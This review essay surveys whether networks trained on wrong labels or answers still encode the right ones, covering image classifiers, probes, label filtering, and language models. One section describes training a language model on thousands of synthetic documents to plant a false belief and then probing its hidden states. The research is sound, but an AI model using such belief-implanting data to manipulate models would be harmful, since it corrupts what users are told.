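
Photographs need a different control task from words, because a word appears many times and a photograph usually appears once. If every picture gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new pictures, so accuracy on the control task is always at chance. Cropped or recolored copies of each picture could replace the repeated words. The experimenter would give all copies of a picture the same random label, fit the probe on some copies and test it on the others.

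The control could also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all internal states at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, to measure how well the probe can do using position alone. For pictures, the random labels could depend on average color instead.

Control tasks assume that the features don't encode the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own probing method scored 74.5% on a control task. In a network that has memorized its training labels, the assumption fails for those labels because training has stored them. The experimenter should therefore draw new random labels for the control task after training.

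Ketha and Ramaswamy ran a similar experiment when they fitted MASC with shuffled labels on networks trained on correct labels. The next table compares that result with the recovery rate of MASC fitted with true labels on memorized networks, both at p = 80%. The last column follows from the relative gains in the paper. A probe that always returned the true class would match 28% of the shuffled labels with ten classes, and about 20% with 100 or 200.

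| Network and dataset | Recovery rate, MASC with true labels | Shuffled labels that MASC matched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 99.96% | about 29% |
| CNN, MNIST | 98% | about 35% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 86% | about 42% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 85% | about 96% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3% | nearly 100% |

The 99% recovery rate for the MLP on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence about the features. On MNIST, MASC could reproduce very few arbitrary labels, so the high recovery rates there are much better evidence that the mislabeled digits remained separable by true class. The strength of the evidence from Fashion-MNIST is between the two.

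The comparison is only approximate. The two columns come from different networks and often from different layers, which may explain the odd result for Tiny ImageNet. A network that memorizes wrong labels also has to distinguish individual pictures, so a probe might fit arbitrary labels more easily from its features than from those of a network trained on correct labels. A proper control would fit a probe to new random labels using the features of the network that memorized the wrong ones.

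### Decoded, learned or used

Many results show that a probe can decode the true class. For the mislabeled pictures, the best evidence is the noisy-label MASC probe's recovery rate on the CNNs, which is 91% for MNIST and 79% for Fashion-MNIST at p = 40%.

Showing that training was responsible is harder. For new pictures, most of Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks meet this standard at lower corruption degrees. The max-sum network trained on noisy answers also meets it, as does the network that Anagnostidis and colleagues trained with data augmentation, which reached 76.2%, compared with an untrained baseline of 40.6%. The same network trained without augmentation does not meet the standard.

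Ketha and Ramaswamy don't report recovery rates on mislabeled pictures for untrained networks. Comparing trained and untrained networks would be easy to interpret, because an untrained network's features don't depend on the labels. A probe on those features would find a mislabeled cat no harder to recognize than a new cat, unless it had memorized the mislabeled cat's label. If an untrained CNN matched the trained CNN's 91% recovery rate on MNIST, training would have added nothing to that result.

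In Baldock and colleagues' VGG16, neighbors of mislabeled pictures voted for the true class more often in the early layers than at the raw input. They didn't compare this with an untrained VGG16, but in Anagnostidis and colleagues' untrained ResNet-18, k-NN accuracy hardly changed across the four stages, so random layers may not produce such a rise.

The most convincing evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues. They edited a vision transformer, and without any probe it gave the true label for most of the mislabeled ImageNet pictures. With 1,000 classes, neither the pixels nor random weights could produce that output, so the network must have learned to recognize those classes.

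None of this shows that the intact network uses the true class of a mislabeled picture. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks can encode properties that their task doesn't require. Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the information that a probe relies on and measuring whether the network's behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that such experiments have found that a probe's accuracy need not match the information's importance to the task.

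If a network uses the cat information in an image of a cat that it calls "dog", that information still pushes the output toward "cat", but the memorized label outweighs it. Han and colleagues' theory describes such a network. Merullo and colleagues' experiment fits the theory, since the true class usually appeared after they removed the competing weights, but their edit also altered the features. Replacing the output layer with a probe's weights has a similar limit, because it shows that a new output layer could use the features, but not that the original one did.

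A direct test would keep the weights fixed and remove, from one layer's features, the directions that separate the true classes. If the network's score for "cat" then dropped on cats mislabeled as dogs, the true-class information had been affecting the output. The test would work best in a middle layer. Near the output, the direction that separates cats from dogs may also carry the memorized answer "dog", so removing it would disturb both the true-class information and the memorized answer.

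## Can the network's output be repaired from its features?

Repairing a network's output tests whether the network could use the true-class information in its features, while removing the true-class directions from a layer would test whether it does use them. Suppose a network that memorized wrong labels classifies many new pictures of cats as dogs. If someone can correct this by changing a few weights, using only the training pictures and their corrupted labels, then the features held the information in a form the network could use. A high probe score alone doesn't establish that, because a probe may compute something that the rest of the network can't.

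### New weights for the output layer

The output layer gives class j the score wⱼ · h + bⱼ, where h holds the penultimate features, wⱼ holds the weights for that class, and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. VeLPIC, the linear probe from the 2026 paper, has one direction vⱼ of length 1 for each class. It computes this direction from the features of the training pictures with that assigned label. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each wⱼ with vⱼ and set all the biases to zero, so that the score became

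vⱼ · h.

VeLPIC compares these same numbers when it runs on the penultimate layer, and softmax doesn't change which is largest, so the edited network gives the same answer as VeLPIC for every picture. MASC can't be copied into the output layer this way, because its scores contain squares of the features and an output layer computes only weighted sums.

They tried the edit on copies saved during training, without training them further. In most of the MLPs, CNNs and AlexNets, it raised test accuracy throughout the later part of training. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give the numbers. Unlike Merullo and colleagues' edit, this one leaves the features unchanged, so the whole gain comes from computing the output from them differently.

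These weights fit the training labels badly, so ordinary training doesn't arrive at them. At p = 40% with ten classes, a network that gave every training picture its true class would match only 64% of the assigned labels, and training moves the output layer toward a closer match.

The edit also says something about the mislabeled pictures themselves. For a few networks, Ketha and Ramaswamy measured how many assigned labels the edited network still matched. Below 100% corruption, the figure settled near the share of training labels that were correct. If c is the share of wrong labels, and the edited network matches a share a of the correct labels and a share m of the wrong ones, then it matches

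(1 − c)a + cm

of all labels. Take c = 36% and a total of 64%. If the network still matches 95% of the correct labels, it matches only about 9% of the wrong ones, compared with nearly all of them before the edit. The penultimate features of these networks therefore supported two different readings. The original weights returned the assigned labels, and the new ones mostly did not. We can't tell how often the new answer was the true class, since a cat labeled "dog" could also have become a "truck".

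### Where the edit fails

The edit did not help ResNet-18, and at low corruption it made the network worse. No probe of its later layers had done better than the network itself, so there was nothing to transfer from them. MASC had found extra information near the input, but Ketha and Ramaswamy leave open whether that information can be transferred to the output.

Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50% of the labels wrong. They then checked whether each mislabeled picture's features lay closer to the mean for its assigned label or to the mean for its true class. The features were closer to the assigned label's mean for 29.0% of these pictures after the first of four stages and for 99.7% after the last. Most of the other architectures they tried showed the same change, but in MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, the final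 figure was only 21%. New weights for the output layer may therefore correct the mislabeled pictures in some architectures but not in others.

Replacing the network's layers with better ones does not repair its output. Fan and Li took layers from a ResNet-18 trained on correct labels and put them, without retraining, into the one trained on wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 45 to 49 points, whichever layers they replaced. A layer works only with the kind of features it was trained on. VeLPIC avoids this problem because it computes its weights from the same features that the output layer receives.

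The same edit should also raise an untrained network's accuracy above chance, so a successful edit doesn't prove that training put the class information into the features. Ketha and Ramaswamy's comparison of VeLPIC before and after training only partly answers whether training added the information, because they used the best layer of each network and the edit can use only the last layer.

### Editing the network in mid-training

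The corrupted labels remain in the training data after the edit, so further training could undo it. To test this, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks for 40 epochs, replaced the output weights with VeLPIC's directions, and then trained for another 60 epochs on the same labels. They did this once for each network and corruption degree, so small differences may be due to chance.

Test accuracy usually jumped at the edit. It then often declined, though typically not as far as it would have without the edit. We would expect a decline because once the edited network outputs "cat" for a cat labeled "dog", the gradient again pushes the output toward "dog".

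The CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two networks in which MASC recovered the most mislabeled pictures, kept most of their gain at low and moderate corruption. The CNN on CIFAR-10 soon returned to about the accuracy it would have had without the intervention, and the MLP on CIFAR-10 at p = 80% ended up worse than it would have been. Resuming training was generally not worthwhile. Ketha and Ramaswamy got the best accuracy at almost any epoch by not intervening in training and running VeLPIC on a well-chosen layer.

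### Relabeling the pictures and retraining

If the wrong labels undo the repair, one can try to correct them first. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) continued training the same network for up to 30 epochs on the training set that MASC had relabeled.

This procedure used the true labels of a fifth of the test set to choose the layer for MASC and to stop after three epochs without improvement. The other four fifths provided the test accuracy. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the VeLPIC edit of what one can achieve with corrupted labels alone.

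Relabeling can also spoil correct labels. If MASC corrects a share r of the wrong labels and spoils a share s of the correct ones, the number of wrong labels falls by

r − s(1 − c)/c.

The second term is largest when c is small, because more correct labels can then be spoiled. On Fashion-MNIST at p = 20%, MASC corrected 81% of the wrong labels and spoiled only 9% of the correct ones. But 82% of the labels had been correct, so the spoiled labels canceled half of the corrections, and the number of wrong labels fell by 41%. The next table gives this net reduction for each network. A negative number means relabeling added errors.

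| Network and dataset | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 88% | 89% | 86% | 71% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 41% | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| MLP, MNIST | 77% | 39% | 20% | 8% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | −0.1% | 0.3% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | −92% | −27% | −4% | −12% |

Retraining improved test accuracy for the networks in the first four rows, sometimes by a lot at high corruption. It barely helped the MLP on CIFAR-10 or AlexNet on CIFAR-100, whose labels had hardly changed. At p = 20%, it slightly reduced the accuracy of the MLP on CIFAR-10 and of AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the number of wrong labels had nearly doubled. The retrained networks were mostly no more accurate on new pictures than the MASC probe that had supplied their labels.

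The number of corrected labels doesn't fully explain the results. The CNN on CIFAR-10 improved although at least nine in ten of its wrong labels remained. AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet improved slightly at 40% corruption and above, although it had more wrong labels than before. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that it matters which pictures get new labels. The stopping rule may also have helped, because it uses correctly labeled pictures to choose when to stop training. Ketha and Ramaswamy report no control in which a network continues training on the old labels with the same rule.

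### Filtering out suspicious labels

It is easier to notice that a label is wrong than to find the right one. If the neighbors of a cat labeled "dog" vote for anything other than "dog", the label is suspicious, and one can drop the picture without knowing what it shows. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, built a method on this idea:

1. Train a preliminary network on the noisy labels.
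2. For each training picture, find the k pictures with the most similar class scores (the numbers that go into softmax).
3. Let these neighbors vote with their assigned labels.
4. Drop the picture if the vote disagrees with its own label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the pictures that remain.

An imperfect vote can still remove most of the wrong labels. Suppose 36% of the labels are wrong, and the vote disagrees with 80% of the wrong labels and agrees with 90% of the correct ones. The pictures that the filter keeps then include 7.2% of the original set with wrong labels and 57.6% with correct ones, so only about 11% of the remaining labels are wrong. The filter also shrinks the training set and removes some correctly labeled pictures that look unusual.

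It may seem odd that the method works, because the preliminary network trains on the same bad labels and its class scores are the least likely place to find the true class. In Baldock and colleagues' networks, neighbor votes close to the output almost always matched the network's prediction. If the preliminary network had memorized every label, the vote would match all of them, and the filter would drop nothing.

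The likely reason is that the preliminary network hasn't memorized everything. Networks usually fit correct labels first, and Bahri and colleagues trained theirs for only 20 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for 100 to 150 on larger image sets. They don't report how many wrong labels the networks had fitted by then. They also used 500 neighbors for the image sets, which averages out many random errors. On the small dataset where they varied the number of neighbors, the results changed little over a wide range.

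They also prove a guarantee for two classes. If S is the smallest distance between any two mislabeled examples, the vote finds the wrong labels with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

K₁ log²(1/δ) log(n) / Δ² ≤ k ≤ K₂ min(S^D, Δ^(D/α)) n.

Here n is the number of correctly labeled examples, D is the number of features, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. The guarantee covers examples whose class probability differs from one half by at least Δ, and α describes how smoothly that probability changes with the features. The lower limit ensures enough votes to average. The upper limit keeps the neighborhood small enough to contain few mislabeled examples. But the proof takes the features as given. A network that memorizes can move the cats labeled "dog" close together, which makes S very small, and then there may be no k that satisfies both limits.

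### How well filtering works

In most experiments, Bahri and colleagues also had a small set of pictures with trusted labels. The next table shows test error averaged over 11 noise levels from 0% to 100% (the paper's totals divided by 11), with 5% of the labels trusted and the rest redrawn from all classes. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Network trained on all labels | Neighbor vote on its class scores | New network after filtering | Network trained on trusted labels only |
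|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.1% | 23.0% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| SVHN | 45.0% | 42.2% | 14.7% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.3% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.5% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 92.9% |

Filtering cut the error sharply on four of the five datasets, but the result is weaker evidence about features than it appears. When trusted labels are available, the method trains one preliminary network with the noisy labels and one without, then keeps the one that does better on held-out trusted pictures. At high noise, this is probably the network trained without the noisy labels. When a network was trained on all the labels, a neighbor vote on its class scores was hardly more accurate than the network's own output.

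The experiments without trusted labels are more relevant, because the filter then relies on a network trained on the noisy labels. On MNIST, filtering did at least as well as the competing methods for every type and level of noise. On CIFAR-100 it was only average, and the Gaussian classifier of Lee and colleagues did much better. Bahri and colleagues attribute this to the filter's use of 100 class scores as features, since neighbor votes tend to work less well with many features. The choice of k may also matter. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, so a vote among 500 neighbors must include other classes.

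Filtering also did worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the label errors followed a fixed rule, such as labeling many cats "dog". The neighbors of a mislabeled cat then often have the same wrong label, so a vote among them doesn't reveal the error.

Once a filter has flagged suspicious pictures, *machine unlearning* methods try to remove their influence from the existing network. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes the goal for wrong labels as finding weights that make the network behave as if it had been retrained without the flagged pictures, using much less computation than retraining. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method with a similar goal that adds and subtracts changes in weights and doesn't need access to the training data. Both approaches change the weights directly, so their success would not show that the features had kept the true class.

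### Correcting labels before the network memorizes them

Someone who can still influence training can simply stop it early instead. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) compare MASC on fully trained networks with the accuracy of the same networks under early stopping. On MNIST, the early-stopped MLP stayed above 90% at corruption degrees up to 80%, where MASC on the fully trained MLP reached 83%. On Fashion-MNIST, the two were close. With AlexNet on CIFAR-100, MASC did better than early stopping at corruption degrees below 60%.

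Most current methods correct the labels while the network is still training. Kong and colleagues did so with neighbor votes, starting again from new weights in each round. A common alternative is to train on a mixture of the assigned label and the network's own prediction,

λ × (assigned label) + (1 − λ) × (prediction),

where λ estimates how likely the assigned label is to be correct, usually from how easily the network fits it. Fan and Li point out a weakness. A low λ automatically gives the prediction more weight, even though the network may have learned that prediction from the same wrong labels.

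The evidence for this comes from CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators got 40.2% of the labels wrong. Many of the labels that the method rated as most trustworthy were wrong, and for these the prediction, which was the proposed correction, repeated the wrong label 99.7% of the time.

TRACE separately estimates how reliable the assigned label and the network's prediction are. If s is the estimated reliability of the label and t is the network's confidence in its prediction, the label gets weight s and the prediction gets weight (1 − s)t. A picture counts less in training when s and t are both low. TRACE uses the network's features to estimate s. Early layers tend to place a cat mislabeled as a dog among cats, and late layers tend to place it among dogs, so TRACE lowers s for pictures whose similarities to other pictures change a lot from layer to layer. Unusual pictures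 with correct labels can change in the same way, so TRACE combines this sign with the training loss and whether two networks agree.

The table shows test accuracy for three existing methods with and without TRACE. All three act during training to keep the network from memorizing wrong labels. CIFAR-10N has human labels too, and its worst version also has 40.2% wrong labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% random errors | CIFAR-100, 80% random errors | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N |
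|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not listed | not listed | 67.7% | 47.8% |
| DivideMix → with TRACE | 94.4% → 94.9% | 59.6% → 61.0% | 89.2% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 56.0% |
| RoLR → with TRACE | 95.7% → 96.2% | 66.2% → 68.0% | 92.3% → 92.8% | 62.3% → 63.1% |
| ANNE → with TRACE | 96.2% → 96.6% | 73.0% → 74.2% | 93.0% → 93.5% | 66.0% → 66.6% |

On human errors, the existing methods gain 7 to 25 points over ordinary training, and TRACE adds less than one. The part of TRACE that uses features contributes even less. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 with 50% random errors. Features may still be useful for correcting labels, since ANNE, the strongest of the three, selects pictures partly by their nearest neighbors, but it does so while the network is still training.

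Features from a network pretrained on other data have a similar advantage, since they were formed without the wrong labels. But Li, Fan and colleagues' ImageNet-trained networks lost most of that advantage within 40 epochs of training on wrong labels. Repair after memorization therefore mostly helps someone who has only the finished network. Even then, the final layer may be the wrong layer to use, since in those networks the gradients of the last four blocks indicated the true class far more often than the final features did.

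## Do language models that give wrong answers keep the right ones inside?

A language model also chooses from a fixed list, but of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. At each token of a text, the model computes features at every layer, and its output layer scores every possible next token. If the model gives a wrong answer, we can search its hidden layers for the right one, as with the mislabeled cat. The closest parallel to that case is a model that researchers deliberately trained on wrong answers.

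### Memorized wrong sums

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on two tasks. The first was adding two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the 40,000 training sums, they replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit. For example, the training set gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. The second task was answering two-step questions about invented people. To name the crush of Adam's mentor, the model has to know that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew's crush is Helen. Here, too, 5% of the training answers were wrong.

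As usual, the models learned the right answers before they memorized the wrong ones. By training step 4,000, the addition model gave the true answer for nearly all the mislabeled sums. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end of training it returned almost all of them. Unlike most of the image classifiers, it still got nearly all new problems right. The low share of wrong answers in the training data probably helped, and Du and colleagues expect accuracy on new problems to collapse if that share is high enough.

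Du and colleagues looked inside the addition model with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the numbers from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The lens has no weights to fit, so it can't learn to add. They used it to read the first digit of the answer at the equals sign. After the third of the four layers, the lens gave the true digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the fourth layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

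The 50% may mean that the third layer had not finished the calculation and held only a rough sum. Adding just the two thousands digits and guessing whether there is a carry would also give the right first digit about half the time.

In the model for two-step questions, a linear probe trained on true answers identified the right person for more than 30% of held-out mislabeled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. Du and colleagues also trained a larger model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture from scratch on the addition task. Again, the true digit appeared in earlier layers, and the memorized digit replaced it in later ones.

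### Does the model use the right calculation to give the wrong answer?

A model could compute part of the right answer without using it. Du and colleagues tested for this by removing information about the person in the middle of a two-step question (Drew, in the example) from the model's features. They trained linear probes to identify this person, removed the directions the probes relied on, and repeated both steps until a probe was right less than 10% of the time. They then let the model continue from the altered features.

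To answer a new question, the model must identify Drew to get to Helen. For a memorized question, it could go straight to the stored answer. Yet removing the middle person also substantially lowered the probability of the memorized wrong answers, though less than it lowered the probability of right answers to new questions. The model was therefore using a correct intermediate result to produce a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the right final answer also affected the output.

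In the addition model, the researchers copied the activity of neurons from an early version, saved before memorization, into the final one. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced the model's tendency to give memorized answers, while new sums stayed correct. For 3536 + 4028, the model had memorized 6108 instead of the correct answer, 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error had an activity of 2.07 on this sum before memorization and 0.18 afterward, although its overall pattern of responses to other sums had changed little. The wrong answer was stored as an exception in a neuron that still took part in ordinary addition. Similarly, in Liu and Lu's modular-addition networks, filtering the frequencies in each neuron's weights separated the rule from most of the memorized errors.

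A memorized answer apparently draws on several digits at once, including some that contribute little to the first digit of a correct sum. Blocking the parts of the first layer that carry the thousands digits to the equals sign harmed new sums more than memorized ones, while blocking the parts that carry the hundreds digits harmed memorized ones more.

Du and colleagues also ran an experiment without a probe or any change to the model. They added the correct first digit to the end of a mislabeled sum and let the model write the rest. It completed the true answer almost perfectly, although that answer had never appeared in training. So the model could still do the sums whose wrong answers it had memorized. But the extra digit changes the prompt, so this doesn't prove that the model computes the full sum when it gives the memorized answer.

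### Models trained to accept a false fact

Du and colleagues' wrong answers were exceptions to a rule that 95% of the training answers followed. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied models whose new training text was consistently wrong. They made 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained each version on 10,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated one false claim as true. One of their false claims is that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978 (it was founded in Albuquerque in 1975). By "belief", Sutradhar and Roger mean only that a model behaves as if the claim were true.

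Sutradhar and Roger then checked whether anything inside the models still marked the claim as false. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, it estimates how changes in that layer's numbers would affect the final layer, and uses this estimate to translate the numbers into token scores. They put a claim in the prompt, took the ten highest-scoring tokens just after it, and counted how many were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They averaged this count over the middle layers and over many claims.

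| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false claim | False claim from another version's training | 0.324 |
| Trained on one false claim | Its own false claim | 0.006 |

A value of 0.324 means about one falsity word in every three lists of ten tokens. After training, the false claim a model was trained on produced no more of these words than a true claim did in the original model. The lens still detected other false claims, so training hadn't made it useless. Lenses fitted separately to the trained models gave similar results. But the signal for other false claims also fell by about 40%, so training affected more than the one claim.

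Du and colleagues looked for the right answer itself, while the Jacobian lens was used here to look for a sign that a claim is wrong, so the two results may not conflict even though they look opposite. A model might still store "1975" without producing the word "false" when a prompt gives 1978.

Another model in the same study shows why the low score isn't enough to tell whether training erased the truth. Sutradhar and Roger trained it to accept any claim placed between special markers in the prompt, including claims it had never seen. Between the markers, false claims scored 0.013 and true ones 0.010, about the same. But this kind of training did not make the model more likely to accept false claims without the markers, so it must have kept much of what it had learned about the facts, even though the lens showed almost no sign of it. A score near zero means only that the model is not marking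 the claim as false in that prompt.

The two kinds of training might still affect the right answer differently. An addition model trained on data with 5% wrong answers must add correctly to fit the other 95%. But recalling the correct founding year, 1975, doesn't help a model predict 10,000 documents that say 1978. We therefore expect the right answer to remain longer when wrong answers are isolated exceptions. Testing this would require training the same model both ways and looking for the right answer with the same probe.

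### Ordinary mistakes in arithmetic

Most wrong answers from language models don't come from deliberately wrong training data. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on adding three-digit numbers. They collected 800 problems, half of which the model got wrong, and fitted probes to its features at the equals sign. In the late layers, one set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy, and another predicted the first digit of the true answer with over 90% accuracy.

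In the second result, the probes must have found the true digit for at least about 80% of the problems the model got wrong, because the problems it got right account for at most 50 of the 90 percentage points.

These were clean-label probes, so they might have learned to do the addition themselves. To check, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan showed that probes could read nearly every digit of the two input numbers at the fifth layer, with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have found the sum there too, but they found it only in much later layers. A probe might still finish a calculation that the model has mostly done. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan favor an explanation like this, in which the features contain partial, noisy information about the sum and the probe recovers the sum from it.

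They also used the probes to detect errors in word problems and asked the model to redo each suspicious step. With the best prompt wording, the model corrected only 11.8% of the 178 wrong steps that the probes had flagged. The prompt did not include the digit that the probes had found, so the model had to find the error itself.

### Recognizing an answer the model doesn't give

Researchers usually test factual questions slightly differently, by showing the model a question with a possible answer and probing whether its features indicate that the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that information about whether an answer is right is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model's internal states can indicate one answer while the model gives another. But their error detectors did not work well on datasets they weren't fitted on,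 and Orgad and colleagues concluded that there is no universal signal of truth.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the disagreement into a measurement. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and they added the true answer if it hadn't come up. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated

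K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

Three of the scores used only the model's output. Two were versions of the probability that the model would write the answer. The third was the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe fitted on other questions. The probe used the model's features after the model had processed the question and the answer.

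Gekhman and colleagues give the example of a question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The example has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer put the right one ahead in three pairs (K = 3/8), because the model strongly favored "BMW". Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 5/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

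Across models and question types, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score. This is a relative difference, so if the best output score ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

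This information was hard to use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised the share of correct answers from 21.2% to 23.7%. The share would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models because their method requires so much computation. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* examines larger models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, using only their answers. It attributes many of their factual errors to a failure to retrieve stored facts. This supports the idea that models store facts they don't express, without relying on a probe, but it can't show where in a model those facts are.

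### Is the hidden answer already in the output scores?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge isn't hidden in the inner layers. They gave models premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and they made the other half by changing one detail in a valid conclusion. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe on its features could tell most valid conclusions from invalid ones, even for forms of argument the probe had not been fitted on.

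They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is closely related to K, but K compares only answers to the same question, whereas AUC usually compares examples across the whole dataset.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the answer becomes YES. A language model's yes-or-no answer depends on the margin

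m = (score of YES) − (score of NO),

and the model answers YES if m is above zero. Suppose the margins are 5, 6 and 7 for three valid conclusions and 2, 3 and 4 for three invalid ones. The model says YES six times and is right half the time, but the AUC of its margins is 1. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 makes every answer correct, and nobody has to look inside the model.

Qwen3-0.6B behaved similarly. Its margins were all positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they ranked the conclusions well. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

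| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Advantage of the probe, as reported | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

In the smallest model, the probe's AUC is only 0.076 higher than that of the model's own output scores, and in the larger models the difference is about 0.01. Comparing the probe with the smallest model's answers instead makes almost everything the probe finds seem to be missing from the output. That comparison is misleading because AUC measures only ranking, while the answers also depend on a badly placed threshold.

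Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the question and the answer words in five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while ranking quality changed much less. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the smallest model's average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, which raised accuracy to about 82%. The ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same, so the examples mainly corrected the threshold.

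The threshold did not explain everything. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged incorrectly, the probe was right 63.4% of the time. In another task, the smallest model had to say where an ant would be after two or three moves on a grid. The probe's AUC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587, a larger gap than in any of the logic tests. With four to six moves, neither measure did much better than chance, so there was little for a probe to find.

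### Does the threshold explain the 40% gap?

It can't explain the gap directly, because K compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and a new threshold doesn't change which of two answers has the higher score. Gekhman and colleagues had also already compared the probe with a score like Villuri and colleagues' margin, the probability of "correct". That probability increases with the difference between the scores of the two possible verdicts, so it ranks answers exactly as a margin does. It was the best output score in every setting, and the 40% is the probe's advantage over it.

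But another result from Villuri and colleagues may explain part of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues had the model answer "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues replaced answer words with arbitrary letters, larger models' margins sometimes reversed. For the 4B model, with one order of the options, the AUC fell to 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Gekhman and colleagues' letter scores can't have been reversed, since they beat the other output scores, but using letters may have made those scores less accurate. Villuri and colleagues did not test the factual questions. Repeating Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with words such as YES and NO would show how much of the gap remains.

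The probe may also be picking up on an answer's form as well as its correctness. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple properties of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For the 4B model under strict grading, these properties reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with the probe's 0.818. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the right answers used to fit the probe were the model's most likely ones and matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from much more random sampling. The probe could therefore have learned partly what a typical, well-formed name looks like. Comparing answers to the same question controls for how hard the question is, but not for how the answers look.

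### What "knowledge" means in each case

These studies often use the same word for different findings. The next table compares them with the image experiments.

| Case | Where the wrong answers came from | What the researchers read | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Wrong labels on individual pictures | The true class, from a picture's features | The features still separate the picture by its true class |
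| Du and colleagues | Wrong answers to individual sums and questions | The true first digit or person | Earlier layers compute at least part of the right answer |
| Sutradhar and Roger | Documents that agree on a false claim | Words for falsity | The model marks the claim as false |
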